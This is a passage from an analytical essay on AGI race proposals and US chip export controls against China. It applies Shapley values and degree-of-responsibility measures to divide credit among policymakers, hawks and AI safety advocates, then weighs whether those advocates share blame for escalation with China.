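Aschenbrenner's conclusion was unusual among safety writers, many of whom had been warning against a race for years. Their reason is easiest to see in a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, who worked at or with Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

In the model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take, from 0 to 1. Care slows a team down, so each team's score is its skill minus its care, and the highest score wins. The chance of catastrophe is one minus the winner's care. Suppose the leading team has a skill of 0.6 and its rival 0.5, each knows the other's skill, and each thinks a victory for the other would be as bad as a catastrophe. The rival is then willing to take almost no care, which gives it a score of nearly 0.5. To stay ahead, the leader must keep its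 care down to 0.1, so it wins with a 90% chance of catastrophe.

More generally, the leader's care equals its lead divided by the hostility between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. Hostility is 1 in this example and would be 0 if neither team minded who won. Doubling the lead to 0.2 or halving the hostility to 0.5 would raise the leader's care to 0.2 and cut the chance of catastrophe from 90% to 80%.

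Safety advocates who support chip controls want to increase the lead, while those who oppose a race fear an increase in hostility. A loud government programme to beat China to AGI might increase both. In the model, the leader takes the same care with a lead of 0.2 and a hostility of 1 as with a lead of 0.1 and a hostility of 0.5, so a programme that doubled both would make nobody safer. The model leaves out a great deal, including spying, negotiation and the possibility that the rival isn't racing, in which case the programme could start a race.

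In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that talk of a race is dangerous even when no race exists, because it makes cooperation harder and encourages people to cut corners. In its charter, published the same year, OpenAI said it was concerned that the last stage of AGI development might become a race without time for safety. The company promised that if a safety-conscious project came close to AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

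Safety authors also attacked the new proposals. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the case for racing is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give one country a decisive advantage, its rivals would have strong reason to stop that country by force. If it would not, the reason for racing disappears. The argument is weaker than it sounds, because an advantage could be large enough to be worth having but too small or uncertain to justify a war.

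Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, made a similar case in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) with Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a Manhattan Project for superintelligence assumes that China would not interfere. They expected China to sabotage an American project, first by hacking training runs and, if that failed, by attacking data centres, and they expected America to do the same to a Chinese project. They called this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and thought governments could use it to deter any attempt at dominance. They also wanted to keep chips and dangerous models away from terrorists, and to build more chips in the United States.

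*Superintelligence Strategy* argued that a crash programme was a bad way for America to win, but it did not call for friendship with China. Two hawks, Schmidt and Wang, wrote it with a safety advocate. Schmidt had chaired the NSCAI, and two months earlier Wang had taken out a newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI war". The paper proposed deterrence instead, which works only if each government can see how close the other is to superintelligence. Satellite photographs can show data centres but not better algorithms. Threatening to bomb data centres is also unlikely to calm the rivalry.

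Dario Amodei of Anthropic took a third position. In October 2024, a month before the commission reported, he proposed that a coalition of democracies use its control over chips to gain a clear lead in powerful AI, then offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up competing. The physicist Max Tegmark, whose Future of Life Institute had called for a pause in AI development in 2023, dismissed the plan as a delusion, arguing that nobody would win because nobody knew how to control powerful AI.

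Amodei returned to the subject in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable model. He expected AI that was better than almost all people at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027, and thought building it would take millions of chips. If China could not get the chips, he argued, the United States and its allies might be the only ones to have such systems for a while. They could then use those systems to build better ones and make a temporary lead last.

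Amodei's position is hawkish, and its logic is close to Aschenbrenner's. But Amodei wanted the government to enforce export controls and let companies build AI. He did not ask for a crash programme, under which Anthropic would have had less freedom. His view matters more for policy than Aschenbrenner's, since export controls exist and his company has lobbied to keep them.

Safety writing can also encourage a race that its authors oppose. In April 2025 a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which competition with China pushes an American company to keep using an AI system it should not trust. In one ending the AI kills everyone. A month later Vice President JD Vance said he had read it, and when an interviewer asked about slowing down, he wondered whether China would pause too. He took from the scenario its point about competition with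 China, which Kokotajlo's group had made to explain the danger.

### The Genesis Mission

The commission can only advise, and Congress did not create the AGI programme. The nearest thing in official policy is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order (*Launching the Genesis Mission*, Federal Register, 2025) begins by saying that America is in a race for dominance in AI, and calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

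The project itself is about science. The Energy Department is to build a platform that joins its supercomputers, the government's scientific data and AI models for particular fields. Researchers would use it to test hypotheses and automate experiments. The order gave the department 60 days to list at least 20 challenges, in areas such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology and semiconductors, and 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to show the platform working on one of them. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) set the goal of doubling the productivity and impact of American science.

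The order never mentions AGI. It provides no money, since only Congress can do that, and makes much of the work "subject to available appropriations". The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of US economic output in their peak years, which would be roughly $120 billion a year today.

The Genesis Mission could plausibly have come about without safety writers. The Manhattan Project created several of the Energy Department's laboratories, so the comparison comes naturally there, and Energy Secretary Chris Wright had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project for months. The laboratories had been asking for a large programme of AI for science since 2020. In July 2024 Senators Joe Manchin and Lisa Murkowski proposed $2.4 billion a year for one, about a fiftieth of what a crash programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would cost. Aschenbrenner's essay had come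 out a month earlier, but the laboratories' plans were years older.

People use "AGI Manhattan Project" for very different things, as the table shows.

| Proposal | Goal | Who would do the work | Plans for controlling AI | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hammond, 2023 | Safer AI, and an end to racing between companies | The leading companies, in secure government data centres | The main purpose | A magazine article |
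| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | Superintelligence before China | Merged companies under government control | Research during the time that a lead would buy | A widely read essay |
| The commission, 2024 | AGI before China | Private companies with long contracts and priority for supplies | None stated | A recommendation to Congress |
| Genesis Mission, 2025 | Faster scientific research | The Energy Department, its laboratories and partner companies | Security checks on users, data and models | An order in force, dependent on money from Congress |

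Official documents therefore contain both the slogan and a formal recommendation to race to AGI, and a government AI programme borrows the slogan. But there was no funded crash programme to build AGI by late May 2026, when Dubach compared Aschenbrenner's predictions with events. Most of the technology and data-centre forecasts he examined had come true or were on course. However, the companies had not merged, Congress had not spent trillions, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for The Project. Export controls had loosened. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some of the deadlines run to 2028 or later.

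No AGI Manhattan Project exists, so it is hard to credit or blame anyone for one. The essay was probably at most a contributing influence on the commission's recommendation. Hawks had been talking about a race for years, Palantir's chief executive had already compared AI to the atomic bomb, and companies stood to profit. As a rough judgement, if the essay had never appeared, there was perhaps a two-in-three chance that a commission with these members would still have asked for a very large AI programme against China by the end of 2025. The chance that it would have named AGI as the goal was lower, maybe one in two. The wider movement had more influence on that choice of goal than any one writer. Safety advocates had argued for more than a decade that AGI was possible and would matter more than any other technology, and some hawks accepted this while ignoring the advocates' other arguments.

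## How should credit be divided when several actors could each have been enough?

When two groups could each have persuaded a president alone, the but-for test credits neither, even though at least one of them did persuade him. When a policy needs several actors at once, the test has the opposite problem. It lets each actor claim full credit, because the policy would have failed if any one of them had been missing, and the claims total more than 100 percent.

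Business partners face the same problem when they divide a profit that none of them could have earned alone. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced game theory's best-known answer, the Shapley value, in 1953. It credits each actor with the average of what they add to the outcome over every order in which the actors could join. Some effective altruists have recommended that donors use it instead of counterfactual impact to work out what their money achieved. The worked examples below all use illustrative numbers to show how the measures behave, not to estimate anyone's real influence.

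### How the Shapley value works

The calculation starts with a list of actors, called players, and a number v(S) for what each group of them, or coalition S, could achieve. Shapley (1967), in the RAND paper *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, puts the players in a random order, with every order equally likely. The players join one at a time, and each adds something to the total, or nothing. A player's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all the orders.

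As a formula, for player i among n players:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every coalition S that does not include i, and |S| is the number of players in S. An exclamation mark means multiplying a whole number by every positive whole number below it, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1, or 6, and 0! is 1 by convention. The last bracket is what i adds to S. The fraction in front of it is the share of all orderings of the players in which exactly the members of S come before i.

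Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, in *The Shapley Value*, a set of lecture slides, give the theorem that made the method popular. Only one way of dividing an outcome has all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole outcome.
- Symmetry: two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
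- Additivity: a player's share of two outcomes together is the sum of its shares of each.

The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Shapley value* lists three properties and omits the rule about null players, because its version of efficiency already implies it. One of the three, additivity, lets an analyst divide the credit for the ban on AI chips and for the equipment controls separately, then add the results.

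### Either group would have been enough

Take three players: the leaders (L), meaning the president and his senior advisers, the safety network (A) and the traditional hawks (H). The policy passes if the leaders back it and at least one of the other two makes the case. A coalition therefore scores 1 if it contains L and either A or H, and 0 otherwise. Three players can join in six orders:

| Order of joining (illustrative game) | Player whose arrival makes the policy pass |
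|---|---|
| L, A, H | A |
| L, H, A | H |
| A, L, H | L |
| A, H, L | L |
| H, L, A | L |
| H, A, L | L |

The leaders make the difference in four of the six orders, so their Shapley value is 2/3. The safety network and the hawks each make the difference in one order, so each gets 1/6. Under the but-for test, the leaders' counterfactual impact is 1 and the other two groups' is 0, because the policy would have passed without the safety network or without the hawks, but not if both had been absent.

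Shapley worked out the same game in his 1967 paper, with gloves in place of policies. One trader has a right-hand glove, two traders each have a left-hand glove, and a pair sells for a dollar. The owner of the right-hand glove gets 0.667 of the dollar and the other two get 0.167 each. In Shapley's table, when there are eight left-hand gloves, the owner of the only right-hand glove gets 0.889 and the others get 0.014 each. If eight think tanks, agencies and committees could each have made the case for chip controls, the same division would give the president who accepted it about 89% of the credit.

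### When each group adds something

Often neither group alone could have secured the whole policy. Suppose the policy that the leaders, the hawks and the safety network produced together is worth 1, the leaders with only the hawks would have produced one worth 0.6, and the leaders with only the safety network would have produced one worth 0.4. These numbers are again illustrative, and could represent the breadth of the controls.

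| Order of joining | L adds | H adds | A adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, A, H | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| L, H, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| A, L, H | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0 |
| A, H, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H, L, A | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| H, A, L | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Without the leaders, the whole policy would have been lost, so their counterfactual impact is 1. Without the hawks, 0.4 would have remained, so their impact is 0.6. By the same reasoning, the safety network's impact is 0.4. Each figure correctly measures what one actor's absence would have changed, but they sum to 2, twice the policy that passed, so they can't be treated as shares of credit.

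The result also depends on how far the two groups' efforts overlap. In the table they don't overlap, since 0.6 and 0.4 add up to 1. Suppose instead that the hawks have a 60% chance of convincing the leaders, the safety network has a 40% chance, and the two chances are independent. Both groups fail 24% of the time, so the policy has a 76% chance of passing. The Shapley values are then 0.42 for the leaders, 0.22 for the hawks and 0.12 for the safety network. The safety network's share of the total falls from 20% to about 16%, because some of its effort goes into persuading leaders whom the hawks would have persuaded anyway.

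### Who counts as one player?

The division of credit can depend on who is counted as a player. In the game where either group would have been enough, the leaders could be split into two people who must both agree, such as the president and his national security adviser. That split can change the safety network's share of the credit, even though the network has the same arguments and the same rivals as before.

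With four players there are 24 orders. The safety network now makes the difference only if both leaders have already joined and the hawks have not. That happens in two orders:

- President, adviser, safety network, hawks.
- Adviser, president, safety network, hawks.

Two orders out of 24 is 1/12, so the network's share has halved. The hawks also fall from 1/6 to 1/12, and each leader gets 5/12. If the commerce secretary's agreement is necessary as well, the network's share drops to 1/20. Other regroupings in the same illustrative game have other effects:

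| List of players | Leaders, together | Safety network, together | Hawks, together |
|---|---|---|---|
| One leader, one safety network, one group of hawks | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Two leaders who must both agree | 5/6 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Three leaders who must all agree | 9/10 | 1/20 | 1/20 |
| Two groups of hawks, each enough | 3/4 | 1/12 | 1/6 |
| Two safety groups, each enough | 3/4 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

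The properties that uniquely determine the Shapley value apply only once the players have been chosen, and they include no rule for choosing them. A critic could therefore inflate the safety network's credit by counting all hawks as one player, and a defender could shrink it by listing the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department separately.

Shapley knew that splitting a player into several could change the shares. In his 1967 model of farmers who pool their land and labour, he noted that shares barely change when each player is already small compared with the whole. But an American president is a large player in chip policy. The problem is therefore worst when a few powerful actors are involved, which is also when people most want to divide credit. An analyst can limit the problem by fixing the list of actors before calculating and by reporting how the shares change under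 other reasonable lists.

### Degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern base an actor's degree of responsibility on the smallest number of other facts that would have to change before the outcome depended on that actor. If that number is N, the degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1). An actor who was not a cause scores 0. The measure does not divide a fixed total among the actors.

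Their main example is an election. If a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone by switching, so N is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, five others would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so N is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

In the game where either group would have been enough, the outcome would depend on the safety network if the hawks stayed silent. Because that is one change, the network's degree of responsibility is 1/2. The hawks' degree is also 1/2, and the leaders' is 1. A degree of 1/2 means that the network was one change away from being necessary, not that it gets half the credit, since the three degrees add up to 2.

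The network's degree stays at 1/2 if the leaders are split in two, because the hawks' silence is still the only change needed. The degree is steadier than the Shapley value in this respect, but just as sensitive to how one counts the hawks. If the Pentagon and the State Department could each have carried the argument alone, both would have to fall silent, and the degree would drop to 1/3.

Degree of responsibility also handles preemption better, as in the case where the cabinet secretary signed the safety-minded official's draft after a hawkish colleague had dropped a plan for the same rule. The Shapley value gives the official and the colleague 1/6 each, although the colleague wrote nothing, because it depends only on what each coalition could have achieved. Hart (2008), in *Shapley Value*, calls it an "a priori evaluation" of a player's prospects, meaning one made before anything has happened.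 Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility is 1/2 for the official and 0 for the colleague, because the colleague's plan never became a cause of the rule.

Even that 1/2 depends on what the analyst holds fixed. If that includes the fact that the colleague never produced a draft, the rule depends on the official alone, whose degree is then 1. Chockler and Halpern discuss the same difficulty with Suzy, Billy and the bottle, and doubt that it is reasonable to imagine the backup failing when it would almost certainly have worked.

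Experiments suggest that ordinary judgements are closer to this measure than to the but-for test. The survey *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes work by the psychologists Tobias Gerstenberg and David Lagnado, who had groups play a triangle-counting game and asked participants how responsible individual members were for the result. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted the answers better than either a simple counterfactual model or one that scored people by how far their own counts were from the truth. This is evidence of how people assign responsibility, not proof that they do it well. It may help explain why both admirers and critics credit safety advocates with a good deal of influence even on policies that hawks also wanted.

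Chockler and Halpern left out intentions and the other options that an actor had, both of which matter for moral blame.

### Opponents

Nvidia fought many of the chip rules, so a calculation that includes only supporters makes the policy look easier to pass than it was. There are at least three ways to include an opponent, and they give different answers.

Suppose Nvidia lobbies against a policy, and the leaders need support from both the hawks and the safety network to pass it. Without Nvidia's lobbying, support from either group would be enough. The policy passes. The number of groups needed in each case is illustrative.

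The simplest approach is to leave Nvidia off the list and treat its lobbying as fixed. All three supporters are then necessary, so each gets 1/3 of the credit.

An analyst could also count Nvidia as a player whose lobbying starts when it joins the order. Nvidia then blocks a policy that would otherwise have passed whenever it joins after the leaders and exactly one of the two groups. That happens in 4 of the 24 orders, so Nvidia's Shapley value is −1/6. The leaders get 1/2, and the hawks and the safety network get 1/3 each, so the four values still add up to 1.

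Shapley's own definition produces something stranger. For him, v(S) is the amount that a coalition can be sure of winning whatever everyone else does. A coalition without Nvidia has to assume that Nvidia will fight it, and a coalition that includes Nvidia can count on its standing aside. Under this reading the leaders need any two of the three others, and Nvidia gets a positive share:

| How Nvidia enters (illustrative) | Leaders | Safety network | Hawks | Nvidia |
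|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a fixed part of the background | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | not a player |
| As a player that brings its lobbying | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −1/6 |
| As a player whose consent a coalition can win | 1/2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

Nvidia's 1/6 measures its bargaining power, meaning how much its cooperation would have been worth to the others, not its share of the credit for a policy it opposed. Shapley developed the value for players who might strike a deal and share the proceeds, where a positive number for a powerful holdout makes sense. For a policy that has already passed, the treatment with a negative share is closer to what people mean by credit.

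Shapley also warned that his definition gives overly pessimistic figures when opponents could make threats that would badly hurt them to carry out. A chip company might threaten to move its headquarters abroad, and taking that threat at face value would make a coalition look weaker than it was. He pointed to a version by the economist John Harsanyi that accounts for the harm such threats would do to whoever carried them out.

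The same methods work for policies that failed. The GAIN AI Act, for example, failed in 2025 after both Nvidia and the White House opposed it. Suppose, for illustration, that it would have passed without opposition, and that either opponent could have stopped it alone. Neither then had any counterfactual impact, because the other would still have stopped the bill. The Shapley values are −1/6 for Nvidia, −1/6 for the White House and 1/3 for the bill's supporters, and they add up to 0 because nothing passed. If the White House would have dropped its opposition without Nvidia's lobbying, only Nvidia's opposition counts, and the values become −1/2 for Nvidia and 1/2 for the supporters.

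### The chip ban and the equipment controls

The measures can be combined with a guess about what would have happened without CSET's alumni in office. Without them, the ban on AI chips had perhaps even odds of arriving by January 2025, while equipment controls were likely to come anyway, with say an 80% chance. The working assumption is that the alumni and the leaders would have been enough without the other hawks.

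| Policy (illustrative) | Chance without the alumni | Alumni's counterfactual impact | Alumni's Shapley value | Alumni's expected degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on AI chips | 50% | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.75 |
| Equipment controls | 80% | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.60 |

The Shapley value for the chip ban is an average over two possible histories. In one, the hawks could have persuaded the leaders by themselves, and the alumni get 1/6. In the other, they could not, so the policy needed both the alumni and the leaders, and the alumni get 1/2. If the two histories are equally likely, the alumni's average share is 1/3. Because the Shapley value is additive, averaging the shares gives the same answer as dividing the average outcome. The last column averages degrees of 1/2 and 1 in the same way. Chockler and Halpern use such averages when someone is unsure how the world works.

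The alumni get more credit for the chip ban than for the equipment controls on all three measures, but the size of the gap varies. Their counterfactual impact is two and a half times as large for the ban, while their degree of responsibility is only a quarter larger. If the two policies count equally, the alumni's Shapley share across both is about 28%.

The assumption about the alumni and the leaders is more doubtful than the 50% figure. If the White House team would have had only a 50% chance of winning without its allies at the Pentagon and the State and Energy departments, the team's Shapley value for the chip ban falls from 0.33 to 0.25. If it would have had no chance, the value falls to 0.17. The team's counterfactual impact is 0.5 in all three cases.

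That difference arises because the methods require different amounts of information. The but-for test requires one alternative history for each actor. The Shapley value requires a number for every coalition of actors, which means seven for three actors and 1,023 for ten. Most of those coalitions correspond to situations that never occurred in Washington and that no official has testified about. Historians have looked hard for evidence of what hawks would have done without CSET's alumni, but much less for evidence of what the alumni could have done without hawks.

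### Sharing credit or choosing what to do next

Effective altruists disagree about whether to use Shapley values when deciding where money should go. The case for using them begins with how counterfactual impact can mislead donors. Suppose two donors have $1,000 each. A joint project costs $2,000 and does 15 units of good. Each donor could instead fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10 units. If each expects the other to join the big project, each counts 15 units as the impact of joining, compared with 10 for going alone. Both join, and they do 15 units of good instead of 20. Shapley values credit each donor with only 7.5 units for the joint project, so both fund their own projects and do 20 units in total.

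Critics answered by changing the example slightly, so that the other donor has already paid $1,000 towards the joint project. The remaining donor then chooses between adding 15 units and adding 10, and would choose the worse option by counting only half of the 15. The British philosopher Derek Parfit had made a similar objection in the 1980s to dividing benefits by the number of people who produce them. In his example, four people can save a hundred trapped miners by standing on a platform, and a fifth is ready to take any empty place. One of the four could instead go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. Dividing the miners equally credits each rescuer with 25 lives, so staying seems better than saving ten, but leaving would save 110 people in all because the fifth person would step in.

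Defenders of the Shapley value replied that these cases misuse it. Money already spent is part of the background, so its donor should not count as a player. With only one player left, the Shapley value equals the counterfactual impact. In Parfit's case, they argued, a calculation that includes the ten other people gives the rescuer a higher value for leaving. Both replies seem right, but they depend on accurate facts about what others will do, and with those facts the donor could have compared the two outcomes directly.

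Another reply is stronger for a large funder. Other donors watch what it does and adjust, so their decisions are seldom final, even when they seem to have decided first. If Open Philanthropy always waited to see which chip research other foundations would pay for, those foundations might learn to wait too. But a large funder can account for this reaction when it estimates what its own choice would change, and it can talk to the other foundations directly.

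Actors often do better by talking to each other than by relying on either counterfactual or Shapley values. Suppose three think tanks each have an independent 50% chance of producing a proposal that wins over the White House. Success is worth 8 units and each attempt costs 2. One attempt gives an expected net gain of 2 (half of 8, minus the cost), and so do two attempts, since the chance that at least one succeeds is 75%. Three give only 1. Yet the Shapley value of each of three attempts is a third of the expected 7 units, or about 2.3, which is more than the cost, so three think tanks that followed it would all go ahead. Using counterfactual reasoning, the last one would see that its attempt added only 1 unit of expected value, less than its cost, and would stop. But if all three had to decide at once without talking, they could not use counterfactual reasoning to decide which should drop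 out.

A critic of the Shapley value argued that donors choosing what to fund should instead get better at estimating counterfactuals. One advocate of the Shapley value eventually conceded that it was the wrong tool for that choice, but added that the critic's advice amounts to telling people to get the correct answer. The critic still saw a use for Shapley values in assigning credit afterward and in judging track records.

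Shapley values suit the question of who deserves credit for the October 2022 chip controls. They depend on which actors are included, but the shares add up to one policy, whereas a donor who asks ten grantees for their counterfactual impact may hear about the same rule ten times. A donor deciding whether to fund more work on chip controls needs to estimate how much the next grant would change. Hawks in both parties are already pressing Congress for controls, so the grant could make little difference even if safety advocates earned a third of the credit for the last policy. It could make a large difference if the hawks lack something that only the grant would pay for, such as a workable way to check where chips are.

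## What does their influence imply about blame for escalation with China?

Safety advocates seem to have mattered most to the ban on AI chips and less to the other measures against China. Influence on a policy is only the start of a case for blaming them for worse relations with Beijing. The full charge needs five claims to be true:

- The advocates made the policies more likely.
- The policies added to the escalation.
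- The added escalation did harm.
- The advocates could have foreseen that harm.
- Nothing they achieved makes up for it.

Biden's 2023 executive order shows why influence on US policy is not enough to establish blame for escalation with China. Groups with AI safety funding had their best-documented role in the order's reporting rules, but those rules mostly applied to American companies, and Beijing had little reason to object to them.

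### China's countermeasures

China first responded mildly to the October 2022 controls, filing a complaint at the World Trade Organization that December. From 2023 it imposed its own trade restrictions, which grew broader. The table lists the main Chinese steps beside the American or allied ones that came before them.

| Chinese measure | What came before it | Known role of safety-funded groups in the earlier step |
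|---|---|---|
| Licences for gallium and germanium exports, July 2023 | Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment, at Washington's request | Former CSET staff worked on the American plan |
| Licences for graphite exports, October 2023 | Tighter American chip rules, three days earlier | RAND analyses may have informed the rules |
| Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, December 2024 | American limits on memory chips and equipment, a day earlier | None documented, though former CSET staff were in the White House |
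| Licences for seven rare earths, April 2025 | Trump's tariffs on most of the world | None |
| Wider rare-earth controls, October 2025 | Extension of the Entity List to subsidiaries of listed companies | None known |

The Wire China says the 2022 controls "triggered a cycle of tit-for-tat retaliation". The order of events alone can't prove that, but the link is hard to doubt for China's December 2024 ban on mineral exports. According to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), observers widely saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's chip restrictions. *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, describes two of its clauses. One barred sales of goods with both civilian and military uses to American military users. The other generally barred sales of the three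 metals and of very hard industrial materials to anyone in the United States, and set stricter checks on graphite.

China makes 99% of the world's primary gallium, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). But shortly before China's export ban, the US Geological Survey estimated that losing all Chinese gallium and germanium could cut US output by $3.4 billion, or about 0.01%. The rare-earth controls of 2025 hurt far more and helped make Washington back down in that year's trade war. Those controls began as a response to Trump's tariffs, which nobody attributes to safety advocates.

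Washington also retaliated against China. In May 2025 it restricted sales of chip-design software to punish China for holding back rare earths, and it lifted the restriction in July after Beijing agreed to resume some rare-earth exports. After Trump and Xi reached a truce that autumn, China suspended its general ban on the three metals and its newer rare-earth controls, but kept the ban on sales to the American military.

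China's reaction to the November 2026 American rule on rented computing power shows that retaliation is a choice. Its Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). A week later the ministry extended the suspension of the minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* (2026) links this restraint to Xi's relationship with Trump and his wish for calm before a Communist Party congress in 2027. Zhao Minghao of Fudan University told the paper that Beijing "retains a re-escalation switch" in case the next American step goes further. On 30 November China imposed new export controls on advanced robots, this time to every country, according to The Business Times' *China rejects US business-risk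 warning, says curbs hurt firms* (2026).

The policies added to the escalation, but unevenly. China's best-documented retaliation for chip policy was a response to the memory-chip rule, and no public evidence ties a safety group to that rule. Critics can fairly argue that the rule repaired the system the 2022 team had built, so the team bears some responsibility for what followed, though less with each later decision by someone else.

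### Was China already trying to do without American chips?

Retaliation is the visible part of the escalation. Critics say that the controls also gave Beijing a strong reason to build a chip industry that no longer needs American technology. Such an industry would be harder to reverse than retaliation.

Gregory Allen argues that Beijing had decided to reduce its reliance on foreign chips long before Biden's export controls. In CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security*, he cites more than $100 billion in chip subsidies that China announced in 2014, and Made in China 2025, a 2015 industrial plan to replace imported chips in key industries. Both came before Trump took office. Allen sees no realistic chance that anyone could have talked China out of this policy, and he says China's plan is closer to decoupling than Biden's controls were.

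Allen presents strong evidence that China wanted self-sufficiency, but weaker evidence of how fast it would have got there. He says Beijing "doubled down" after Trump's trade war and the sanctions on ZTE and Huawei, so American pressure had sped up its push for self-sufficiency at least once before. He cites a CSET study of 21,088 Chinese military contracts from 2020, in which every purchase of AI chips specified an American product, to show that China's military depended on American chips. The study also suggests that five years of official policy had barely increased demand for Chinese AI chips, even in the military.

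After October 2022, Chinese buyers could no longer legally get the best American chips. As Khan and Flynn had predicted, this gave Huawei customers it would otherwise have had to win from Nvidia. The ban probably did not create China's drive for self-sufficiency, but it gave private companies a reason to take part. It is hard to say how much this helped Chinese chipmaking, because the same rule also restricted the machines Chinese factories needed.

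### DeepSeek and the backfire argument

Jacob Davis goes beyond the charge that the controls provoked China, arguing in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (February 2025) that they helped the industry they were meant to hold back. DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, had just released R1, a language model that by his account matched or beat American rivals on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power and money. Buchanan had described AI as a triad of data, algorithms and computing power, and put computing power first. Davis says that by restricting chips, Buchanan's circle pushed Chinese researchers towards more efficient algorithms, and so "bet on the wrong horse".

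The weak point is the claim about what motivated the researchers, which Davis supports with a "broad suspicion among onlookers". DeepSeek's technical reports offer some better evidence. The company trained the model underneath R1 on about 2,000 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and its engineers worked hard to get around the chips' slowed connections. But the first version of the controls allowed the H800, so the case fits Buchanan's explanation at least as well. He told ChinaTalk that officials should have adopted the performance-density test in 2022 instead of a year later.

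DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem" (AI Frontiers, *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, 2025). Efficient algorithms also don't make chips less valuable. A company with ten times as many chips can use the same algorithms to train a bigger model or serve more customers, and DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could copy them. To show that the controls backfired, Davis would have to show that Chinese models are better than they would have been with unlimited access to Nvidia's chips, not only that the shortage made engineers more inventive.

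AI Frontiers' verdict on the controls is mixed, but it judges them a success on chipmaking. Without them, SMIC would have received its first EUV machine in 2019 and might have become the second-largest maker of advanced AI chips. The Commerce Secretary told Congress that Huawei would make only 200,000 AI chips in 2025, whereas China had legally imported about a million of Nvidia's weakened chips in 2024. Huawei's largest source of chips was a shell company that had illegally bought more than two million from TSMC.

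AI Frontiers found that the controls had made little difference to the quality of Chinese models by mid-2025. The controls may have limited how many people could use the models, since DeepSeek had to restrict access to its paid service after R1 came out, presumably for lack of chips. Even that is uncertain, because media reports suggested that up to 80% of China's AI chips were idle in badly run data centres. Some state-owned firms may have bought chips only because the controls had convinced Chinese leaders that chips mattered, though there is little evidence for this.

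Chinese companies still wanted foreign computing power in late 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that by the end of 2027 they would get nearly a third of their advanced computing from rented data centres abroad and another 7% from smuggled chips. So the ban had not stopped Chinese companies from building good models or ended their reliance on American hardware.

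Davis also complains that investors who had overrated computing power lost money at once, when Nvidia's shares fell from $144 to $118 within days of the DeepSeek news, while the advisers who had made a similar bet lost nothing. Most policy advisers lose nothing when they are wrong, and that includes the Treasury officials who doubted the controls. Davis is less fair to CSET. One of its analysts, Jack Corrigan, had argued since 2021 for investing in talent and warned in December 2024 against relying on huge models. Davis dismisses this as hedging, but it could equally show that CSET's staff disagreed with one another, in which case the blame for the ban belongs with particular officials and not with their former employer.

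### How uncertainty multiplies

The advocates' part in the escalation depends on their share in the policies and on the policies' share in the escalation, both of which are uncertain. In purely illustrative figures, the advocates' share in the policies might be between 10% and 50%, with the upper figure suiting the 2022 chip ban and the lower one the later rules, and the policies might account for 10% to 60% of the escalation. Someone who thinks that tariffs, Taiwan and China's own industrial plans explain nearly all of the escalation would choose 10%, and someone who thinks the controls turned a trade quarrel into a contest over technology would choose 60%.

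Multiplying the two low figures gives 0.01, and multiplying the two high ones gives 0.30. The first range spans a factor of five and the second a factor of six, so their product spans a factor of 30. If every value within each range is equally likely and the two shares are independent, the product averages about 0.105 and is below 0.1 a little more than half the time.

A critic who says the advocates caused a third of the escalation and a defender who says they caused 1% can therefore agree on every range and differ only in which ends they pick. The ranges also don't account for the link between the two shares. The policies the advocates influenced most did not all provoke the largest reaction, so a careful estimate would multiply the shares separately for each policy and then add the results. This would probably lower the total, because it would assign the advocates no share of the rare-earth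 controls of April 2025.

### What harm, and what to set against it

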